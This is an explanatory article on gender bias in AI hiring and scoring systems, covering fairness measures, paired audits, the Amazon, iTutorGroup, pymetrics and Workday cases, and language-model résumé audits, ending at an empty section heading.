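# Gender bias and inequality in AI systems: the documented cases and the explanations for them

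## What does gender bias in an AI system mean, and how is it measured?

Gender bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic difference in how the system treats or portrays people of different genders. Researchers have looked for it in software that ranks job applicants, recognises faces, chooses who sees an advertisement, sets credit limits and helps doctors diagnose disease. Some systems have favoured men and others women, and the results often change when race is considered along with gender. The findings disagree partly because researchers measure bias in different ways, and two reasonable tests can give opposite results for the same set of decisions.

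### From examples to scores

At the core of such a system is a model, a mathematical rule with adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through examples, called the training data. Suppose a company wants software to rank job applicants. Its developers collect the files of past applicants and turn each file into features, such as years of experience, degrees and the words in the résumé. They pair each file with the answer the model should learn to give, perhaps a recruiter's rating or a later performance review. The computer then adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs come close to the recorded answers. The model turns a new applicant's features into a score, and the company picks a cut-off above which people get an interview.

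The answer a model is trained to predict affects what it learns. A model trained on recruiters' ratings reproduces their judgments, including any favouritism. A model trained on performance reviews can learn only from people the company hired. Even if gender is left out of the data, other features, such as membership of a women's sports team, may act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about it.

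A large language model (a "language model" for short) learns from much broader data than an ordinary scoring model. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then tune it on human or written judgements of what a good answer is, a stage called post-training. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues explain that an ordinary scoring model needs data on applicants whom somebody has already rated, while a language model can produce a hiring recommendation from written instructions alone. In their trial, they supplied a job description, a résumé and an interview transcript, and asked for a rating from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They note that post-training suppresses much of the openly discriminatory output that an untuned model would give, but may leave traces of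 bias that are hard to predict.

### Which differences count

Some harms are of allocation, where a system gives one gender less of something, such as jobs, credit or medical care. Others are of portrayal, as when a system writes stories in which every nurse is a woman, or draws a man whenever a user asks for a picture of a chief executive. Evidence of one kind of harm is weak evidence of the other, because a language model that fills its stories with male engineers might still score a female engineer's résumé higher than a man's.

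Bias in allocation can take two forms, which US law has distinguished for decades. In disparate treatment, an employer treats equals differently, for example by marking down a résumé because it has a woman's name at the top. In disparate impact, the employer applies one neutral rule to everybody but gets unequal results. For example, a screening tool might deduct the same points from anyone with an employment gap longer than six months. If more women than men have taken long parental leave, more women lose points.

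Whether such a rule is unfair depends on whether the gap is related to the job. Under the traditional US legal test, too, unequal results don't automatically make a practice unlawful. According to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, the person suing must first show that a particular practice has unequal results. The employer can then argue that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an alternative that works equally well with less disparity.

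### Selection rates and the impact ratio

The simplest measure needs only a count of who applied and who got through. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system recommends or accepts. The impact ratio compares groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The threshold is unreliable on its own when there are few applicants. With ten men and ten women, passing four men and three women gives a ratio of 0.75, and passing one more woman would raise it to 1.0. It therefore makes sense to call a gap adverse impact only when it is also statistically significant, that is, larger than chance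 would plausibly produce.

The four-fifths rule, which comes from the federal guidance on hiring tests, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, has lost much of its official backing in the United States this year. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. OPM, the federal personnel agency, then removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and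 that the withdrawal would not bind other agencies.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, also uses this ratio. It requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish impact ratios from an independent audit, but requires nothing further if the audit finds a disparity.

A weakness of the impact ratio is that it depends on which outcome is counted and which cut-off is used. A tool that passes 98% of men and 96% of women has an impact ratio of 0.98, which is close to parity, but it rejects women twice as often as men. Gaebler and colleagues computed ratios from one set of ratings at several cut-offs. White applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants at a cut-off of 4 and less often at a cut-off of 5, although the estimates were too imprecise to be reliable.

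The ratio of women's to men's pass rates cannot separate bias in the tool from differences between the women and men who applied. If the women are better qualified, a fair tool will pass a larger share of them, so a ratio of 1.0 might conceal a penalty against women.

### How pooling hides bias

The way figures are added up can also make a ratio misleading. For example, a firm might use one tool for two jobs, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants.

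| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 (women) |
| Nursing | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 (men) |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the pooled figures are even. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would pass the tool, even though it has sorted applicants by gender stereotypes. Women's advantage in the other job does not make up for the disadvantage to a woman who wanted to be an engineer.

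Pooling can also create a gap. Suppose one job accepts half of its applicants and another accepts a tenth, with men and women accepted at the same rate within each job. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job, and 20 men and 80 women for the second, then 42 of the 100 men are accepted and 18 of the 100 women. The pooled ratio is 0.43, though the ratio within each job is 1.0. Computing the ratio separately for each job avoids both problems, but the samples are smaller and the results noisier.

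Measuring one trait at a time is another form of pooling. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 white men, 50 of 100 white women, 50 of 100 Black men and 35 of 100 Black women. Women pass at 42.5% and men at 50%, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio of Black to white applicants is also 0.85. Both ratios are above the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for Black women compared with any of the other groups is 0.7. Only an intersectional measurement, which compares combinations of traits, can show this, and it also needs enough people in each combination.

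Real data show a similar but less tidy pattern. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports a field experiment that sent employers in Boston and Chicago invented résumés under Black-sounding and white-sounding names. For sales jobs, women with white-sounding names got callbacks 8.4% of the time, and men with white-sounding names, nearly all of whose résumés went to sales jobs, 8.9%. Among Black-sounding names the order was reversed, with 6.8% for women and 5.8% for men. The gender differences are small, and the overall gender gap in sales was not statistically significant, so they can't support a theory, but they do show why comparing women with men may be the wrong comparison.

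### Two kinds of error

Selection rates ignore whether the decisions were right. Where somebody later finds out who was qualified, who repaid the loan or who had the disease, one can count mistakes instead. In hiring, let "positive" mean qualified, so that selecting an applicant is a positive prediction:

- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the system selects.
- The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects.
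- The base rate is the share of all applicants in a group who are qualified.

The harm from a false positive or a false negative depends on what the system is used for. A false negative in hiring means a qualified person doesn't get the job, and in cancer screening it means a missed tumour. In a police face search, a false positive may put the wrong person under suspicion. Accuracy counts all these errors together, so a system can be equally accurate for men and women but make quite different mistakes about them.

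Comparing a model's error rates for women and men requires knowing the right answers, which is difficult. An employer sees how well the people it hires perform, but usually can't tell how the people it rejected would have done. The recorded answers may also be a proxy for what matters, as when supervisors' ratings are used to measure job performance. If supervisors underrate women, a model with equal error rates against those ratings may still underrate women.

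### Why fairness tests conflict

A selector cannot choose from two groups at equal rates without making errors if their base rates, the shares of applicants who are qualified, differ. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified and 25 of 100 in group B. A selector that makes no errors will choose 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

| Policy | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Errors |
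|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the qualified only | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raise B to 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 25 unqualified people selected |
| Lower A to 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.0 | 25 qualified people rejected |
| Just satisfy the four-fifths rule | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 15 unqualified people selected |

The selector that makes no mistakes fails the four-fifths rule badly, and any policy that takes equal numbers from the two groups makes at least 25 mistakes. The employer can choose which applicants those mistakes affect, but no adjustment to the selector will remove the conflict between accuracy and equal selection. The employer may still have reason to address the gap. Group B may have fewer qualified applicants because the firm advertised in the wrong places, or because the definition of "qualified" has little to do with the work.

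Real selectors do make mistakes, and with them comes a second conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered systems that give each person a probability, and wrote down three conditions that people had proposed as tests of fairness:

1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 70%, about 70% turn out to be positive.
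2. Balance for the negative class: people who are in fact negative get the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people who are in fact positive get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. A method that approximately meets the conditions must also be close to one of those two cases. The theorem does not cover equal selection rates. The error-free selector in the table meets all three conditions but still has an impact ratio of 0.5.

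A simpler version, for yes-or-no decisions, comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It uses one more quantity, the positive predictive value (PPV), which in hiring is the share of selected applicants who are really qualified. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Then:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

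The formula follows from counting the people in each group. In a group of 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, a false negative rate of 20% means that 40 qualified people are selected. If the PPV is 80%, those 40 are four-fifths of everyone selected, so 10 of the 50 unqualified applicants are also selected, a false positive rate of 20%. In another group of 100, with 25 qualified applicants and the same PPV and false negative rate, 20 qualified and 5 unqualified people are selected. Those 5 come from 75 unqualified applicants, so the false positive rate is 6.7%. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 6.7% without changing its PPV, the selector would have to reject 73% of that group's qualified applicants.

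Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over race in COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it marked Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk mark meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, because the groups had different recorded reoffending rates. In the data from Broward County, Florida, the rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With those rates, an imperfect tool that satisfies Northpointe's test cannot also satisfy ProPublica's.

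These results prove that certain fairness criteria cannot all hold at once, whether people or software make the decisions. They do not prove that the gap in any particular system is as small as it could be, since a more accurate model may make fewer errors for both groups. They also do not show that the base rates are sound. "Reoffending" in such data generally means a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. Nor do the results give a reason to prefer one criterion. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend any, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A company that answers a complaint of bias by citing the impossibility theorem has still not explained why it chose its criterion.

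### Paired audits

None of the measures described so far isolates the effect of gender itself. That requires holding everything else fixed, which is nearly impossible with real applicants because employers see things about them that researchers do not. Occasionally an institution runs something close to the right experiment by accident, as when orchestras introduced blind auditions. The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse compared how orchestras treated female musicians before and after that change. Because such cases are rare, researchers design their own experiments.

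Early studies of hiring discrimination sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, one from a minority and one white, matched on height, dress and manner of speech. Critics objected that no two people are identical in everything an employer might care about, and that the actors knew the purpose of the study and could adjust their behavior to suit it. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés instead. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements, typically with four résumés each, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively Black name to one résumé and a distinctively white name to the other. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked them by asking people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested.

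Of the 4,870 résumés, those with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, an impact ratio of 0.67. Because the names were assigned at random, other differences between the résumés average out, and the names must account for the gap. The experiment also showed something the ratio alone would have missed, that a stronger résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more. It raised their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%, but raised the rate for Black-sounding names only from 6.2% to 6.7%.

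The evidence lies in the average across employers, not in any single employer's choice. For 83% of the advertisements, no applicant got a callback. About 8.4% of employers favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones. Some employers in each group would have done so by chance, but chance can't explain the gap between the two groups.

Software can be tested the same way, in a paired audit, which submits applications identical except for a sign of gender or race and compares the decisions. Software is in some ways easier to test than employers, because a tester can run the same application through a model as often as needed, while an employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names. Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and four racial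 or ethnic groups, changing the names, titles and pronouns throughout. To check that these changes conveyed the intended gender and race, they asked each model to identify the applicant's, and in most cases the answer matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. They also reworded the instructions to see whether the result depended on the phrasing.

A paired audit measures the effect of the particular sign of gender that researchers changed, such as a name, rather than the broader effect of gender. A name may also suggest age or social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that names might signal class, but they found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it.

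The more serious gap is that name-swapping audits can miss bias that works through proxies for gender. A tool that deleted every name and pronoun before scoring would pass such an audit perfectly, but could still penalise women through career breaks, hobbies or turns of phrase. When Gaebler and colleagues stripped names and pronouns from their applications, language models could still infer the applicants' gender accurately from what remained, and the impact ratios hardly moved. A clean audit rules out one channel of bias, but it cannot detect the unequal effects of a neutral rule, because the two versions of each application have the same career breaks.

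Results also generalize poorly from one task to another, and audits of language models in different settings have found gaps in opposite directions. Finally, an audit with invented applicants is not a record of real decisions. The résumé study counted callbacks, not job offers or wages, and covered only jobs advertised in newspapers. The Texas school district, as far as the researchers knew, used no algorithm to assess its applicants. Their experiment shows how certain models rate certain files under certain instructions. Finding out whether any woman or man has lost a job that way would require employers' records, where real applicants differ in more than gender.

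## What do the records of real hiring tools show?

Employers rarely let outsiders see how their hiring software treats real applicants, and an applicant may never learn that software played a part. Among the best-known cases, pymetrics is the only vendor for whose tools independent researchers have analysed a large set of actual decisions. Public information about Amazon's experimental résumé scorer comes from people close to the project. The cases against the tutoring company iTutorGroup and the software company Workday rest on allegations that no court has tested at trial.

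### Amazon's résumé scorer

In 2014 Amazon set up a team to automate its search for promising job candidates. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described the project for Reuters using accounts from five anonymous sources familiar with it. The Edinburgh team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The software rated candidates from one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral.

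According to Dastin's sources, the software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and it marked down graduates of two women's colleges. The models recognised about 50,000 terms from past résumés. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants list, such as writing various kinds of code, and more weight to verbs that appear more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

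A shortage of women in the training data doesn't fully explain this. Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women had applied, and recruiters had accepted a tenth of each group. Nothing in that data would lead a model trained to predict the recruiters' choices to penalise the word "women's", because women were accepted at the same rate as men. A penalty would appear only if recruiters had accepted women at a lower rate, or if the model rewarded candidates for resembling a mostly male group. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, favours the second explanation. She argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those it was trained on is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce, and that presumably few of Amazon's engineers had attended the women's colleges. Dastin doesn't say which outcome the models predicted, so either or both explanations could be right.

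Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the software might still sort candidates in other ways that put women at a disadvantage. A verb like "executed" may act as a proxy for gender even though nobody would think to list it as a gendered word, and there were tens of thousands of other terms to check.

Dastin's headline ties the project's end to gender bias, but his sources also gave a more basic reason. The software often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, after executives lost hope for the project.

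It is unclear whether any woman lost a job because of the tool. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had seen the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if recruiters browsed the lists and then judged people for themselves, although candidates near the top of a list are more likely to be noticed. The case is good evidence that a résumé model can learn to penalize women, but it doesn't show how large the penalty was, because neither side gave selection rates for women and men.

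### iTutorGroup's age limits

Software can also discriminate without learning anything from data. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In a lawsuit, the EEOC (2023) alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

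One applicant discovered the rule by applying twice, according to K-12 Dive's account of the EEOC's complaint. She first applied with her real birth date, and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. She had in effect run a paired audit with a single pair. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed thousands of résumés because employers' decisions vary for many reasons, but a fixed rule produces the same result from the same information every time, so one pair can be enough to expose it.

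The EEOC brought the case under the federal law against age discrimination. By the agency's account, the rule also treated the sexes differently, since the software would reject a 57-year-old woman but not a man of the same age. The agency didn't say in its announcement how many of the rejected applicants were women.

iTutorGroup denied the allegations and agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. The settlement prohibits it from discriminating by age or sex if it starts again, and from asking for a birth date before it makes a job offer, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records. A rule of this kind is easy to remove once somebody finds it, because a programmer can delete the line. Amazon's engineers had no such line to delete.

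### The pymetrics records

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence about hiring software in use. It uses records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it request the removal of confidential information but gave it no veto over the findings.

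Pymetrics assessed applicants with 12 or 16 short online games instead of a résumé. The games were designed to measure traits such as planning ability, processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people who already did that job for the employer, and trained the model to tell them apart from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 58.2% of applications passed. The employer made the final choice, but a position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at anyone the model had not recommended.

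This method rewards people for resembling current staff, as Amazon's may have done. If an employer's staff are mostly men, and men play the games somewhat differently from women, the model could favour men even if it has no data on gender. But the games remove one route for bias, because game data doesn't include an applicant's colleges, clubs or choice of verbs.

pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model it built. In an earlier study, which the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. In general, a constraint of this kind makes the computer accept a slightly worse match to the training data in return for more even selection rates.

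Researchers at pymetrics had previously pooled all the applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. They then applied the four-fifths rule and a significance test to each position separately, because pooling can hide gaps, as in the engineering and nursing example. Some gaps will look significant by chance across hundreds of tests, so they also corrected the results to limit the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

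| Group | Selection rate | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 55.1% | 17 (1.75%) | 0.56% |
| All men | 55.7% | 1 (0.10%) | 0.02% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 (8.48%) | 43.84% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 71 (9.67%) | 35.43% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 57 (6.70%) | 19.61% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 45 (5.23%) | 19.47% |
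| Hispanic women | 56.7% | 8 (1.21%) | 2.72% |
| Hispanic men | 56.8% | 9 (1.29%) | 4.30% |
| White women | 58.2% | 3 (0.36%) | 0.67% |
| White men | 58.3% | 4 (0.47%) | 0.90% |

For women as a whole, the results are close to parity, with an impact ratio of 0.963 compared with 0.982 for men. Both ratios are below 1 because Bommasani and colleagues averaged over positions, and neither sex had the higher selection rate in all of them. The few large gaps disadvantaged women in 17 positions and men in one, but those 17 attracted few applications. If women had been recommended in these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, 1,218 more of their applications would have passed, or 0.14% of the total. The near-parity may be because the games carry little information about gender or because the constraint worked well for gender, and the records can't show which.

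The results for Black women are very different. Fewer than a tenth of the positions tested had adverse impact against them, but those positions received 43.84% of Black women's applications. Many of those applications passed, so this percentage is not the share that the software unfairly rejected. By the same calculation as before, equal selection rates would have added 7,838 recommendations, or 11.54% of Black women's applications. The corresponding figure for Black men was 10.12%.

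The 43.84% also depends on the comparison group. Bommasani and colleagues compared Black women with whichever combination of gender and race had the highest selection rate for the position, which is a stricter test than comparing Black applicants with the most-selected race. Suppose a tool recommends 65% of white women, 55% of white men and 50% of Black women for a position, and equal numbers of white women and white men apply. The rate for all white applicants is 60%, so Black women's ratio is 0.83 against white applicants but 0.77 against white women. Only the second ratio, which compares two groups of women, is below the four-fifths line. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at race alone, 25.87% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them, which is lower than the figure for either Black women or Black men.

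These figures are therefore weak evidence that the tools penalized women. Black women had a slightly higher overall selection rate than Black men, and white women did about as well as white men. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the gaps between groups defined by both race and gender resemble the gaps between races, regardless of gender. A Black woman applying through pymetrics was still much more likely than a white woman to be assessed by a model that disadvantaged her group, and an audit that compared only women with men would have missed this difference.

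The gaps may have survived the company's attempt to remove them because a constraint evens out selection rates among the people whose data the developer has when it builds the model, and later applicants may be different. Another possibility is that a model can pass the test for gender and for race separately but fail it for the two combined, although this wouldn't explain the gaps by race alone. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they couldn't tell whether a fairer one was available at a similar cost.

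Much of the demographic data is missing. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, and the records lack gender for 52% of applicants and race for 60%. The racial analysis excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave their race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They very likely did undercount the applications affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because employers that allowed the questions may differ from those that did not.

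The records also don't show who would have done the job well, and some critics doubt that games can predict this at all. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't by itself prove that an employer broke the law. The findings come from one vendor with an unusual method, so they may not apply to software that reads résumés. They are even less likely to apply to the language models that employers have started using since 2022.

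### When many employers use one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues also examined people who apply for several jobs through the same vendor, pymetrics. The company kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so a person who did badly took the same results to the next employer. In 42 cases, different employers shared a model, so a rejection by one meant an automatic rejection by the other.

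Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each decision had been independent and every position had rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Among those who applied to ten positions, the share was 4%, though only 522 people applied to exactly ten. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the number of applicants every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce.

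A simulation used the vendor's models to score a random sample of applicants for jobs they had never applied for. All 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 of the 495 models. But a person would have had to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

These results cover all applicants together, so they do not show that women are rejected everywhere they apply more often than men. They suggest that a bias in a widely used tool would be harder to escape than one employer's prejudice, because a woman who applied elsewhere might be screened by the same tool again. The lawsuit against Workday involves software that far more employers use.

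### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used its recruiting software, and that every one had rejected him. HR Dive reports that the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, from which he inferred that software had made them. Their speed is some evidence for this, but it doesn't show what kind of software was responsible, because a simple rule set by an employer, such as rejecting anyone without a certain licence, would be just as fast.

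The complaint describes a mechanism similar to one explanation of Amazon's results. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), Mobley alleges that Workday's software can detect when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommend such candidates less often. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. It says the tools consider only qualifications, not protected traits, and that its customers control their own hiring. Even if the tools consider only qualifications, they could still discriminate, because qualifications can contain proxies for protected traits.

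Because Workday was the vendor and not the employer, the court first had to decide whether someone could sue it. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency because nothing indicated that it recruited candidates. She allowed the claim that it acted as its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it some of the work of rejecting and advancing applicants. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim as a group.

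The original suit concerned race, age and disability, and claims about women came later. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Mobley asked in November 2025 to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination under Title VII and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The court allowed the late amendment.

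On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the claims under the California act, which include sex discrimination. Workday had argued that the act shouldn't protect applicants who lived and sought work outside California. Lin held that it could, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She made no separate ruling on women, according to Maatman and colleagues' summary. Sellers (2026) also reports, in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, that the claims covering women remain in the case. At this stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true, so the ruling is not evidence that the software treats women worse.

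In the same ruling, Lin let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, pursue a claim that the software infers poor health from signs such as medical leave. Her claim concerns disability, but a similar argument might apply to career breaks that women take to care for children.

The most useful evidence may stay private. Workday says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it need not give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, which they could have used to check that statement. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covers the data because Workday's lawyers curated it.

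In the latest step, on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin not to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of nationwide classes, including one for sex discrimination. It also asked her to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case involves three features, which two companies built and each customer sets up in its own way. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored the great majority of the age-discrimination group's members.

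Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to inferring discrimination from rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the software is free of bias, because a few plaintiffs' experiences are not a representative sample. A better test would compare the selection rates of similarly qualified women and men at employers with and without the features. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

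### The law on hiring tools

The law on hiring tools is unsettled in both the United States and the European Union. New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation of Local Law 144, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026), but Bommasani and colleagues note that employers have discretion over whether they count themselves as covered. They add that the city's guidance does not distinguish pooled ratios from ratios for each position, so an audit could miss gaps like those in the pymetrics data. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order binds those agencies but does not repeal Title VII, and applicants such as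 Mobley have continued to press disparate-impact claims in court. The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk, so vendors and employers must meet extra requirements. These were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

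## Do language models favour men or women when they judge applicants?

In most experiments since 2024, language models have rated women higher than men with identical qualifications. The gaps are usually small and vary with the model, the task and the job. In an experiment covering 98 occupations, women did worse than men in male-dominated fields and better in female-dominated ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

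Nearly all of this evidence comes from paired audits, because the pymetrics records end in 2022 and researchers have no comparable set of real decisions from tools built on language models.

### A famous result that turned out to be backwards

The best-known early finding was that language models favour men. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three language models that developers had adapted to compare texts. Such a model turns each document into a long list of numbers. A program then compares the lists for a résumé and a job description by calculating their cosine similarity, a score that is close to 1 when the model represents the two texts as very similar. A recruiter could then read only the résumés with the highest scores.

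Wilson and Caliskan took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including chief executive, engineer and secondary school teacher. They put a first name typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men at the top of each résumé, always followed by the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each job description, they kept the tenth of the résumés that matched it most closely and checked whether men's and women's names appeared equally often among them. Among 160 résumés, for example, a split of 93 to 67 would be statistically significant. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations.

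They reported that men's names did better in 14 of the 27 tests (51.9%) and women's names in 3 (11.1%), with no significant difference in the other 10. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) repeated those figures in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

According to Pin, a company that sells recruiting software, the researchers issued an erratum in August 2026 explaining that a bug in their code had reversed every gender-only result. In the corrected results, women's names did better in 14 tests and men's in 3.

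The correction resolves an oddity in the original paper, which had men ahead overall even though they were behind women within each race. The bug did not affect Wilson and Caliskan's comparisons of women's and men's names within each race. Black women's names did better than Black men's in 18 tests and worse in 4. Among white names, women's did better in 7 tests and men's in 5, and 15 showed no significant difference. Black men's names did worst of all, and did worse than white men's in all 27 tests.

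Even the corrected percentages are easy to misread, because they count tests, not applicants. Women's names had a detectable advantage in 14 of 27 tests, but that doesn't show how large the advantage was.

### Other tests that favoured women

Several groups had found an advantage for women before the correction. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models score résumés and reported a "reverse" gender bias, against men. An and colleagues ran a large experiment with several leading models. According to Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, those models gave women higher scores but marked down Black men. Wilson and Caliskan's corrected results show the same pattern, though the two teams used models in quite different ways. Part of the apparent preference for women may therefore be a penalty on one group of men.

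Gaebler and colleagues audited language models using real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and also found moderate differences. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the models rated women and people of colour above white men.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two job candidates, and all 22 preferred the women. Each model received a job description and two CVs suited to the profession, one with a man's first name and the other with a woman's, and then the same CVs with the names swapped. Each name therefore appeared on both CVs, so differences in CV quality could not produce an overall preference for one gender.

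*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar preference in a Japanese setting. Across 2,976 pairs of scores from five models, candidates with women's names scored 0.162 points higher than otherwise identical candidates with men's names (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203). They also scored 0.141 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. These effects are modest. The average gap in the main score was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the gaps between pairs, so in many pairs the woman would score no higher than the man.

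### From GPT-3.5 to later models

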